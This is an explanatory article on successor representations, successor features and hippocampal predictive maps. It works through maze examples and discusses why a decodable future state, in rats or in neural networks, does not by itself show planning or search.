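# Predictive maps, successor features and plans: what a decodable future state shows

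## Reading the future out of a brain or a network

Memory and navigation depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the mammalian brain. According to the predictive-map hypothesis, its cells encode both where an animal is and where it can expect to go next. The hypothesis bears on a wider question about brains and artificial neural networks. Researchers can often read from a system's present activity something it will do later, but they disagree about what this shows. The system may be planning, or it may only have learned what usually comes next.

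In a well-known study, *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013), rats searched for chocolate milk in a square arena with 36 wells. One well, called the home well, held the milk on every second search. While a rat sat still elsewhere in the arena, cells in its hippocampus often fired in a sequence that lasted about a tenth of a second and traced a path from the rat to the home well. The rat then tended to take a similar path.

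The other case is an artificial network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square of the grid, a simple classifier could predict from the network's activity at a single moment whether the player would later step there and from which side.

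Both groups interpreted their findings as signs of planning, Bush and colleagues after further experiments in which they altered the activity. A sceptic can accept all the measurements and still ask what else could make future states decodable from present activity. Explaining the alternatives requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward which actions to take.

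### Stored values, models and something in between

A state is a situation the learner, or agent, can be in, such as a place in a maze or a position in a game. Each state leaves the agent some choice of actions. An action leads, sometimes with an element of chance, to another state, and arriving there may bring a reward, a number that is positive for chocolate and negative for a shock. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each state. Rewards that lie further off count for less: the theory multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every additional step. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write the value of a state *s* under a policy π as

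$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R(s_{t+1})\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right]$$

where $R(s_{t+1})$ is the reward for entering the state that comes after $t+1$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything chance may do.

For example, a rat might run through a maze with a start, a fork and two arms. The left arm ends in a reward worth 1 and the right arm in a reward worth 0.5. The rat always turns left, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The fork then has a value of 1, because the next step brings the reward, and the start has a value of 0.9.

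How might the rat come by these numbers? Model-free learning stores values and corrects them by trial and error. In its best-known form, temporal-difference learning, the agent changes its estimate after each step from *s* to *s′*:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big]$$

The bracket is the surprise, the gap between the agent's stored value for the state it left and the new estimate after the step. The learning rate η sets how much of that gap the agent closes. Suppose every value begins at zero and η is 0.5. On the first run the rat reaches the reward, and the value of the fork rises to 0.5 while the start stays at zero. On the second run the step from start to fork brings a surprise of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of the start rises to 0.225. The reward's effect on the values spreads back one state per run. The agent ends up with good values without needing to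 know which place leads to which.

In model-based choice, the agent instead learns a one-step model of which state follows each action and what reward each state brings, and it uses the model to work out consequences when it has to decide. It can apply the model repeatedly to produce an imagined sequence of states, called a rollout, and compare the rollout that goes left with the one that goes right. "Search" here means generating alternatives at decision time, comparing them by their consequences and keeping the better one. Search takes a lot of computation. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the number of rollouts an agent needs to estimate a value by simple averaging grows exponentially with their length, which is why practical search programs look ahead only from the current state and use rules of thumb to choose which branches to follow.

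This effort makes the agent more flexible. Suppose an experimenter empties the left arm and places the rat at the end of it to discover the change. A rat with a one-step model can then work out at the start that it should turn right. A rat with stored values still has a value of 0.9 at the start, and must walk the route again before that number falls. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that this is a difference in kind, not in learning speed, because the model-free agent cannot update the value of a distant state without revisiting it.

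In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, which lies between these two. For each state, it stores the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state under a given policy. The agent stores rewards separately and combines the two when it chooses. Carvalho and colleagues contrast a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future given enough time, with a predictive representation, which stores the answers to certain questions in advance. According to Russek and colleagues, the successor representation produces some of the flexible behaviour that psychologists had credited to model-based choice, with less computation at the moment of decision. For instance, an agent using it can adjust to the emptied arm but has trouble when a route changes.

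A successor representation also makes future states decodable. In the example maze, the rat at the start has an entry of 0.9 for the end of the left arm and zero for the end of the right arm, where its policy never takes it. An experimenter who could read those entries would find the left arm represented in the rat's brain before the rat moved. But the rat has not compared its options; the 0.9 summarizes its many past runs to the left.

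### Place cells, replay and theta sweeps

Experimenters cannot read such entries directly, and in the hippocampus they start from place cells. A place cell fires when the animal is in one particular patch of its surroundings, the cell's place field, and is mostly quiet elsewhere. A single cell says little about where the animal is, but a hundred of them together pin it down well. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded between 103 and 250 at a time. They first measured how fast each cell *i* fired at each position *x* while the rat was running, a rate $f_i(x)$, and then turned the relation round. If cell *i* fires $n_i$ spikes in a window of length τ, the probability that the activity stands for position *x* is

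$$P(x\mid \text{spikes})\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\Big)\,e^{-\tau\sum_i f_i(x)}$$

The product favours positions where the active cells usually fire, and the exponential lowers the score of positions where the cells together should have fired more than they did. The formula assumes that cells fire independently and that all positions are equally likely beforehand.

When a rat is running and the decoder uses windows of a quarter of a second, the decoded position roughly matches the rat's actual position. When the rat is still and the windows are 20 milliseconds long, the decoded position sometimes moves rapidly across the arena. This is replay, a brief burst in which place cells fire in the order of a path the animal is not walking at the time. The decoder has no memory from one window to the next, so it does not impose a smooth path. But a path could still appear because neighbouring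 windows overlap, or because a few cells fire in order by chance. To test this, Pfeiffer and Foster scrambled their data 5,000 times in each of two ways, by swapping the cells' identities and by shifting their place fields, and counted how often the scrambled data met the same criteria for a path. For each of the 2,028 events, the resulting probability was 0.02 or less.

Some replay sequences join pieces of paths that the animal has never walked in one go, so replay is not always a recording of the past, despite its name. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reviewed proposals that, besides planning, replay serves to consolidate and recall memories and to support reinforcement learning.

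When an animal is moving, by contrast, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second, a rhythm called theta. Within a single cycle, the decoded position starts at or behind the animal and moves out ahead of it, which is called a theta sweep. As a rat approaches a fork, successive sweeps may go down one arm and then the other. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) starts from this pattern. Sweeps also alternate from side to side in open fields, where there is no fork and nothing in particular to choose between, so the alternation is not by itself a sign that the animal is comparing options, even though it looks very much like that at a fork.

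The direction of the sweeps is more informative, though still ambiguous. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes rats in a maze that often forced them to move sideways to their goal or away from it. The sweeps were still biased towards the goal, more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes. However, there was no significant correlation between the direction of a sweep and the direction in which the rat moved next. Such a signal could be part of a plan, but it could equally be a learned pointer to the place where food tends to be.

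### How a probe works

For artificial networks, and for much human brain imaging, researchers have no place fields to start from, so they train a probe instead. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a quantity from activity, and researchers call the quantity "decodable" if the probe succeeds. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Each recorded unit becomes one axis of a space, so the activity at any moment is a point in that space. Researchers train the classifier on part of the data to find a flat boundary between the points from one condition and those from another. They then test it on data not used in training, because a classifier can memorise its training examples.

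The Sokoban probes are a good example. Each probe predicts whether the player will next enter a given square moving up, down, left or right, or will never enter it again. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for each square, and the probe has 32 weights for each of the five possible answers, 160 in all. For each answer, the probe multiplies the square's numbers by the corresponding weights and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. Bush and colleagues trained such probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

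They scored the probes by macro F1 rather than plain accuracy, because on most boards the player never enters most squares. If "never" were right for 90 per cent of squares, a probe that always gave that answer would be 90 per cent accurate but useless. Macro F1 gives each of the five answers a score between 0 and 1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, and then averages the five scores with equal weight. The probe that always answered "never" would get about 0.19.

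As a second precaution, which matters more for the argument, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board. Some of the future is visible on the board itself, so a probe might predict it without revealing anything about the network. The raw-board probes did far worse than the probes trained on the network's activity, which is good evidence that the information about later moves was in the network rather than computed by the probe.

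### Decodable is not the same as used

Decoding a future state from a network's activity does not show that the network is planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) illustrate this with an imagined language model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From its activity at "4", a probe could decode the 6, the 8 and probably many later numbers, yet the model only needs to add two to the last number. It has no goal and no alternative to reject. Whenever behaviour is regular, as with a rat that always turns left, the present determines the future, so activity that encodes the present also encodes the future.

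Probes can also pick up information that the system has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on past-tense sentences. Tense could not help these networks, since it never varied. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from their activity with about 80 per cent accuracy (chance was 50), about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random vectors it fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, still above chance. In an artificial task on strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues scattered one irrelevant letter at random through half of the strings, and a probe could detect that too.

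*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews safeguards for probing, including the control task, in which researchers assign labels to words at random. If a probe learns those labels easily, it is memorising words, and its success on real labels deserves less credit. The control task is worth using, but it only tests what the probe has learned. To find out whether the network relies on the information, researchers have to change the network's activity and see what happens.

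Hanna and Ameisen did this for a future word. They asked language models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from activity at the end of the request, before the model had written anything. In one model, Llama-3 8B, the probes reached a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activity at that position, in all layers, with activity from a request that had led to a different animal. If that activity determined the animal, the animal should have changed to match. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model they tested, and the original animal usually still appeared. The result shows that the activity the probes used did not determine which animal the model wrote. It does not prove that nothing had been determined in advance, because the models may have held the relevant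 information at several positions at once.

The same gap exists in neuroscience, where Ritchie and colleagues call the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. For example, classifiers working on brain scans decode the direction of visual motion better from the primary visual cortex than from a later region known as MT+, although most cells in MT+ respond to direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Decoding accuracy depends partly on how the signal happens to be distributed across the scan, which may have nothing to do with how the brain uses that signal.

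Probes can also miss information that affects a network's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count objects and transplanted activity between images with different counts. In the final layers, probes could read the count with more than 90 per cent accuracy from the patches containing objects, but transplanting those patches left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but a transplant could flip the answer. So a successful probe is weak evidence that a system uses a representation of its future, and a failed probe is weak evidence that it lacks one.

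Even a probe that detects something the network uses may also be reading much else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analysed a probe for truth in a language model asked to answer "true" or "false". Only about 12 per cent of the features the probe relied on most were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 per cent.

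Interventions of this kind can show that a system uses what a probe reads, but not that it searches. If someone changes the counting model's "4" to a "10", it continues with 12 and 14, so it uses the number but has no plan. The rat in the example maze would likewise choose differently if someone could rewrite the visits it expects to make, and it has no plan either. Nor does a probe show search by being accurate or by decoding states far in the future, since a well-trained predictor in a regular world can produce both results. Evidence of search must come from findings that one would expect if the system searches but not if it only predicts.

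## The successor representation and successor features

The rat in the example maze always turned left. Suppose instead that it runs from the start S to a junction J, then goes to the end of the left arm, L, with probability 0.8 or to the end of the right arm, R, with probability 0.2. A run ends when the rat reaches L or R, and the discount factor γ is still 0.9. The successor representation (SR) of this maze is small enough to work out by hand.

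### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, started from a problem about similarity. An agent that has learned something about one state should apply some of it to similar states, but two places can look alike and lead to very different rewards. Dayan proposed that states are alike, for this purpose, to the extent that the same states tend to follow them. The SR therefore describes each state by its successors. For a fixed policy, the entry for a state *s* and a possible future state *s′* is

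$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')$ is 1 if the agent is in *s′* at step *t* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is a discounted count of visits to *s′*.

This definition, which Russek and colleagues also use, counts the present state as a visit with full weight. Carvalho and colleagues, like the earlier example, start counting one step later, so their entries for later states lack one factor of γ. The difference is only a convention, but it means that the always-left rat's entry for the end of the left arm, 0.9 in the earlier example, is 0.81 from here on.

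To compute M, let T be the policy's transition matrix, in which T(*s*, *s′*) is the probability that the rat moves from *s* to *s′* in one step. T describes the maze and the rat's habits together. The maze allows either turn at J, and T(J, L) is 0.8 only because this rat usually goes left. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and the power $T^t$ gives those for *t* steps. Since the expected value of $\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')$ is just the probability of being in *s′* at step *t*,

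$$M = I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\gamma^3T^3+\dots$$

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this series by γT moves every term one place along, so that γTM equals M without its first term, or M − I. Rearranging gives (I − γT)M = I, and therefore

$$M=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$$

In the maze the series stops after three terms, because no run lasts longer than two steps. A rat at S is at S now, which counts 1. It will be at J after one step, which counts 0.9. After two steps it will be at L with probability 0.8, which counts 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648, or at R with probability 0.2, which counts 0.162. The whole matrix is:

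| Visits expected from | to S | to J | to L | to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.162 |
| J | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, showed that M also underlies personalized PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their relevance to a starting page. The method ranks pages by the share of time that a surfer would spend on each one if they followed links at random and occasionally jumped back to the start. If such a surfer moved through the maze, jumping back to S with probability 0.1 before each step and always from the end of an arm, they would spend about 24 per cent of their time at L and 6 per cent at R, the same four-to-one ratio as in the row for S.

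If the list *r* holds the reward for each state, the value of a state is the sum, over all states, of expected visits times reward:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,r(s'),\qquad\text{or}\qquad V=Mr$$

If L is worth 1 and R is worth 0.5, S has a value of 0.648 + 0.081 = 0.729. Russek and colleagues point out that computing this at the moment of choice takes only a single multiplication of one list by another. But the method requires a lot of storage, since a world with a thousand states needs a matrix with a million entries.

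### Learning the matrix from experience

The agent does not need to know T in order to learn M. The equation M = I + γTM means that the visits expected from a state are the present visit plus γ times the visits expected from whichever state comes next. Dayan used this to learn M by temporal differences, the method that the previous section described for values. After each step from *s* to *s′*, the agent changes the row for *s*:

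$$M(s,\cdot)\leftarrow M(s,\cdot)+\eta\,\big[\mathbf{1}_s+\gamma M(s',\cdot)-M(s,\cdot)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a row with a 1 for *s* and zeros elsewhere, and η is again the learning rate. The rule is the same as before except that a visit replaces the reward. The bracket now holds a row of errors, one for each state.

Suppose the rat begins with a matrix in which every state has a 1 for itself and zeros for everything else, and that η is 0.5. On its first run it goes left. The step from S to J raises S's entry for J from 0 to 0.45, and the step from J to L raises J's entry for L by the same amount. On the second run, again to the left, the step from S to J also passes back part of what J's row has gained. S's entry for L rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.20, so the rat now has some expectation of L at the start of the maze. On the third run it turns right. J's entry for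 L, which had reached 0.675, drops by half, and its entry for R rises to 0.45. S's entry for R stays at 0 until the fourth run. With a learning rate this high, the entries keep changing with the last few turns. With a lower one, they average over many runs, and S's entries for L and R settle close to 0.648 and 0.162.

This process uses no reward, so a rat that wanders through an empty maze learns M just as well. Russek and colleagues say M is arguably a kind of long-run transition model, although it is learned with the same rule that model-free agents use. They also describe agents that compute M from a one-step model just before each decision, and others that update it offline from remembered steps. Finding M in a brain or a network therefore wouldn't show how it was produced.

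### What a row keeps and what it loses

An experimenter who recorded the row for S while the rat was still at the start could predict that the rat would go to whichever arm had the larger entry. The prediction would be L every time, and it would be correct on 80 per cent of runs. As with the always-left rat, the prediction would succeed even though the rat does no search.

The row for S is also the same on the runs that end in R. An SR of this kind can therefore explain a decoder that is correct 80 per cent of the time, but not one that identifies in advance the runs on which the rat will turn right. It could explain the second decoder only if those runs already differed at S, for example because the rat was thirsty, and the rat's states included that difference.

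A row preserves which states lie ahead but only roughly how soon, because each entry combines probability with delay. L has an entry of 0.648 because the rat reaches it after two steps, four times in five. A place that the rat always reached after four steps would have nearly the same entry, 0.656.

Order is harder to recover. In a different maze, the rat goes from J to L with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends its run. From L, it continues to R with probability 5/18. The entry for R from S is 0.9³ × 0.8 × 5/18, which is again 0.162, and the other three entries in the row are also unchanged. An experimenter who decoded both arms from the activity at S therefore could not tell whether the rat would go to either L or R, or to L and then perhaps to R.

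Someone with the entire, error-free matrix could settle this by inverting it, since T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. But the inversion takes extra computation and recovers only the transitions that the policy produces. If the rat always turned left, the entry for R would be zero in every row except R's own, just as if R were unreachable. In an example grid world from Carvalho and colleagues, changing the policy from random movement to the best route raises the entry for one square on the way to the goal from 0.16 to 0.66. Under the best-route policy, squares off that route have entries of zero.

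This dependence on the policy matters when rewards change. Suppose the only reward, worth 1, moves to R and the rat finds out. Multiplying the stored matrix by the new rewards gives S a value of 0.162. That is correct if the rat keeps turning left four times out of five, but S is worth 0.81 if it always turns right. The low value does no harm at the junction, where a rat that compares R, now worth 1, with L, now worth nothing, will turn right. It does matter if the rat has to choose at S between the maze and a side door that leads in one step to a bowl worth 0.5. The door has a value of 0.45, so the rat will choose it over the maze's apparent 0.162 and miss the path worth 0.81.

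Carvalho and colleagues call such values a good first guess, because they are usually better than the old ones and improve further as the policy changes and the matrix catches up. (A blocked or newly opened route is harder to deal with, since it makes the matrix itself wrong.)

### Successor features and stored policies

Most interesting environments have far too many states for a table. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues replaced predicted visits to states with predicted amounts of features. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of a state, such as how much food or water is there. If φ(*s*) is the list of a state's features, and the weights **w** express how much the agent wants each of them, the reward is φ(*s*)·**w**, the sum of each feature times its weight. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal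 that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, so that **w** changes while its surroundings stay the same.

Successor features are the discounted features that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows policy π from then on. Counting from the present state, as before,

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

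Because the weights are the same at every step, they can come out of the sum, and the value of the action is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

If every state has its own feature, ψ is the SR for each action. The assumption that rewards are weighted sums of features excludes no reward in principle, because one can always add the reward itself as a feature. In practice, the choice of features matters, since a new task is easy only if the features already stored can express its reward.

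Successor features solve the problem of cheaply evaluating an old policy on a new task, but that leaves the rat at the side door no better off. Barreto and colleagues' remedy was to store several policies. When a new task arrives, the agent evaluates each of them under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\,\max_{i}\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

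They called this generalised policy improvement. Suppose that L has a portion of food, R has a portion of water, and the bowl behind the side door has half a portion of each. The rat has stored two policies, "go left" and "go right". Their successor features at S, with food first and water second, are:

| Action at S | then "go left" | then "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the maze | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
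| Take the side door | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) |

For a thirsty rat, with weights (0, 1), entering the maze is worth 0 if it goes left and 0.81 if it goes right, and the side door is worth 0.45. The rat enters, repeats the calculation at the junction and turns right. When it had only one habitual policy, it undervalued the maze and took the door. If it wants food and water equally, with weights of 0.5 each, the maze is worth 0.405 under either policy and the side door is still worth 0.45, so it correctly takes the door.

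Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state, if the stored values are exact. If they are off by up to ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ is 0.9. A further theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour:

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big)$$

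where φ_max is the greatest length of any feature list and the $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the tasks for which the agent has stored policies. In words, the agent does well on a task that resembles one it already knows. The bound can be very loose, though. For a rat with the weights (0.9, 0.1), close to pure hunger, it permits a shortfall of 2.8, although the most that any behaviour can earn in this maze is about 0.73. In fact the rat goes left and loses nothing.

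Generalised policy improvement is closer to search than a single SR is, because at the moment of choice it compares options by their consequences. But all the options are stored policies. The agent assumes that after the next action it will always follow one of them, and this assumption can lead to poor choices.

For example, suppose there is a second fork behind R, where a right turn leads to the water and a left turn to a salt lick. The bowl behind the side door now also holds half a portion of salt. The policies "go left" and "go right" now mean turning that way at every fork. One day the rat needs only salt. From S, "go left" ends at the food and "go right" ends at the water, so the maze is worth zero under both policies. The side door is worth 0.45, so the rat takes it. But turning right at the first fork and left at the second would have brought it to the salt in three steps, for a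 value of 0.9³ = 0.729.

The rat has all the knowledge it needs for this route. If it started at J, it would find the salt, because a right turn followed by "go left" leads there and has a value of 0.81. From S, the benefit depends on switching policy two steps later, and the formula has no term for such a switch. A search three steps deep with a one-step model would have found the route. The theorem still holds, since 0.45 is better than the zero that either stored policy would have earned. Carvalho and colleagues describe an extension, the Option Keyboard, in which a further policy chooses the weights for each state, so that an agent can pursue one thing now and another later.

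The method worked well in Barreto and colleagues' experiments. In one, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, while the rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, agents with successor features collected on average more than twice as much reward as agents that reused their old policies in another way, which collected about twice as much as agents that learned values in the ordinary way. In another experiment, a simulated arm practised reaching for 4 of 12 targets and also improved at the other 8. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so it had learned to make predictions about the unpractised targets too, which makes the improvement less surprising.

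*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) describes an agent with one set of weights for reward and another for harm, both applied to the same successor features. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward minus expected harm. Harm counts for more whenever it has exceeded a fixed budget. When the experimenters moved the harmful areas of a small navigation task, the agent could adapt within a few interactions because it only had to learn new weights for harm. An outside observer might think it had replanned its route around the new harmful areas.

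### One representation for many rewards

In large or continuous spaces, where an agent may never see the same state twice, researchers use the successor measure, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to any region of the space instead of to single states. Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution over future states, which a neural network can learn. AIhub's *the successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) describes the SR as a long-horizon dynamics model that depends on the policy. Because the network learns during training to predict distant states directly, it needs no step-by-step rollout, in which small errors would build up.

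The most widely used agents of this type have forward-backward (FB) representations. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives a compact account of them. One network, F, takes the present state, an action and a code *z* that stands for a policy. A second network, B, takes a possible future state. Training adjusts them until the product of their outputs approximates the successor measure:

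$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\;\approx\;F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where ρ(*s′*) is how common the state is in the training data. All this happens without rewards. When someone later supplies a reward *r*, the value of an action is, as always, expected visits times reward:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s')\;\approx\;F(s,a,z)^{\top}\underbrace{\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')}_{z_r}$$

The last sum, an average over stored states, yields a new code, $z_r$. During training, the agent has learned, for each code $z$, a policy that picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. It can therefore insert $z_r$ and act without simulating a sequence of states or practicing further in the environment.

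Several projects in 2026 built on this idea. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "behavior foundation model" for agents that can produce near-optimal behaviour for any reward with little or no extra computation. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* applies FB to agents that must transfer what they learned in simulation to the real world. In both, the agent finds the code for a new reward by linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data.

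Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that there are limits to how general such an agent can be. In a world with finitely many states and actions, the exact successor matrix has full rank, which means that no row is a combination of the others. A product of two lists of *d* numbers can reproduce such a matrix only if *d* is at least the number of state–action pairs. Ignoring actions, the four-state junction maze would need four numbers per state. Any practical agent uses a far smaller *d*, so there are always some rewards for which its estimates of the best achievable value are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. FB training is also circular, because the policy and F depend on each other, and Zheng and colleagues found that it could fail to converge even in small examples.

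They therefore tried a simpler method, "one-step FB", which learns expected visits only for the policy that produced the training data and then picks the best action under those values. Like the rat that valued S at 0.162, it calculates values as if it will go on behaving as it did in the data. Its performance on new rewards was nevertheless 24 per cent better on average across ten simulated control domains, two of which used camera images as input. This matters for the debate about planning because it shows that an agent with a fixed forecast of its own habits, improved by one comparison of actions, can do respectably on goals it never trained for.

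Some objectives cannot be handled this way because they are not sums of rewards. For example, if an agent should spread its time evenly over a building, the value of visiting one room depends on how often it visits the others. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) handles such objectives by searching. Given an objective, the method tries out codes for different policies, scores them using their predicted visits, and keeps the better ones. Finding a successor measure inside an agent therefore would not show that the agent does no search.

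### Reaching new goals and filling in the way there

Other agents learn the successor measure as a by-product of learning which states belong together. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn by imitation in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*. Such an agent uses recordings of behaviour to learn which action to take in a given state to reach a given goal. It often fails when it has seen both halves of a route but never the whole route.

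In the maze, the agent might have seen some recordings that run from S to J and others that run from J to L, but none that run from S to L. Suppose it is asked to go from S to L, and its internal representation of L resembles that of J because L often follows J. Then at S it will respond to the request for L much as it would to a request for J, which it knows how to fulfil. From J it can go on to L as in the other recordings, without ever having represented the whole route.

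Lawson and colleagues encouraged such resemblances with a self-predictive objective. At each point in a recording, the network had to predict its own representation of a later state. They chose the delay at random, with longer delays less likely in the proportions that γ sets in the SR. They proved that the network approximates the SR under certain conditions, including that moves are equally likely in both directions. They then tested simulated robots in mazes where the recordings covered at most four cells and the robots had to reach more distant goals from new starting points. Over eight tasks, some with camera images, the average success rate rose from 26 per cent with plain imitation to 35 per cent with the added objective. In one large maze it rose from 3 to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison on seven tasks, agents that predicted only the next state succeeded 24 per cent of the time,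 against 33 per cent for the full method.

The agents succeeded on some new combinations of start and goal without explicit planning, so such success does not by itself show that an agent searched for a route. But they succeeded less often as goals moved further away, and in the largest maze no method reached the distant goals.

Contrastive learning is a related approach. A network receives pairs of states and learns to tell real pairs, in which the second state came some time after the first, from random ones. Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, again drew the delays in the proportions of the SR. Their network turns a state *x* into a list of numbers ψ(*x*), which is not the ψ of successor features, and a learned matrix A turns this list into a prediction of what will follow. If training succeeds, the distance between prediction and outcome reflects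 a ratio of probabilities:

$$e^{-\frac12\lVert A\psi(x_0)-\psi(x)\rVert^{2}}\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\text{ later}\mid x_0\text{ now})}{p(x)}$$

The numerator is the SR scaled to be a probability, and the denominator is how common the state is overall. In the junction maze, L is four times as likely as R to follow S but also four times as common in the data, so the two arms end up equally far from S. A probe would still be right 80 per cent of the time because it would learn from its own training examples that L is more common, but part of its accuracy would then come from that training rather than from the representation.

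Eysenbach and colleagues used these representations to fill in the states between a start and a goal. They assumed that the representations as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to many dimensions. A state that lies on the way from $x_0$ to a goal $x_g$ then has a Gaussian distribution too, with

$$\text{mean}=\Sigma\big(A\psi(x_0)+A^{\top}\psi(x_g)\big),\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\tfrac{c}{c+1}A^{\top}A+\tfrac{c+1}{c}I$$

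where *c* measures how large the representations may be. If *c* is large and A is the identity matrix, Σ is half the identity, and the mean is the midpoint between start and goal. For a start at (0, 0) and a goal at (4, 2), the most likely intermediate representation is (2, 1). Extending the calculation to several intermediate states still takes only the inversion of a fairly small matrix, and in the simplest case the states lie along a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with up to 46 dimensions.

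They call this "planning", but they state in a footnote that they mean inferring intermediate states, not finding the best course of action. The inferred waypoints show which states usually came between two others in the past. Anyone who decodes them from a brain or a network could mistake them for a plan, because they lead from the present position to a goal. The method does not compare routes, and a Gaussian has only one peak, so two equally good ways round an obstacle could not appear as two options.

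Later work has made the waypoints more adaptable. *MoMo* (2026) uses a similar formula but lets the representations and the matrix A change with a stated preference, so the same start and goal can produce different waypoints. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) also determines how many waypoints to use for each start and goal. It combines a high-level planner that supplies the waypoints with a policy that carries out the movements, and the agent alternates between using them to collect new experience and retraining on that experience. The planner infers waypoints along paths generated by the agent's own behaviour, so a route the agent never takes has zero probability in the distribution the planner is meant to recover.

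## The hippocampus as a predictive map

In 2017 Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that the hippocampus holds a successor representation of the animal's surroundings. In this account, which Carvalho and colleagues review, a place cell signals the discounted number of visits the animal can expect to make to the cell's preferred place. The activity of all place cells at one moment then corresponds to a row of the matrix M, and a single cell's place field corresponds to a column.

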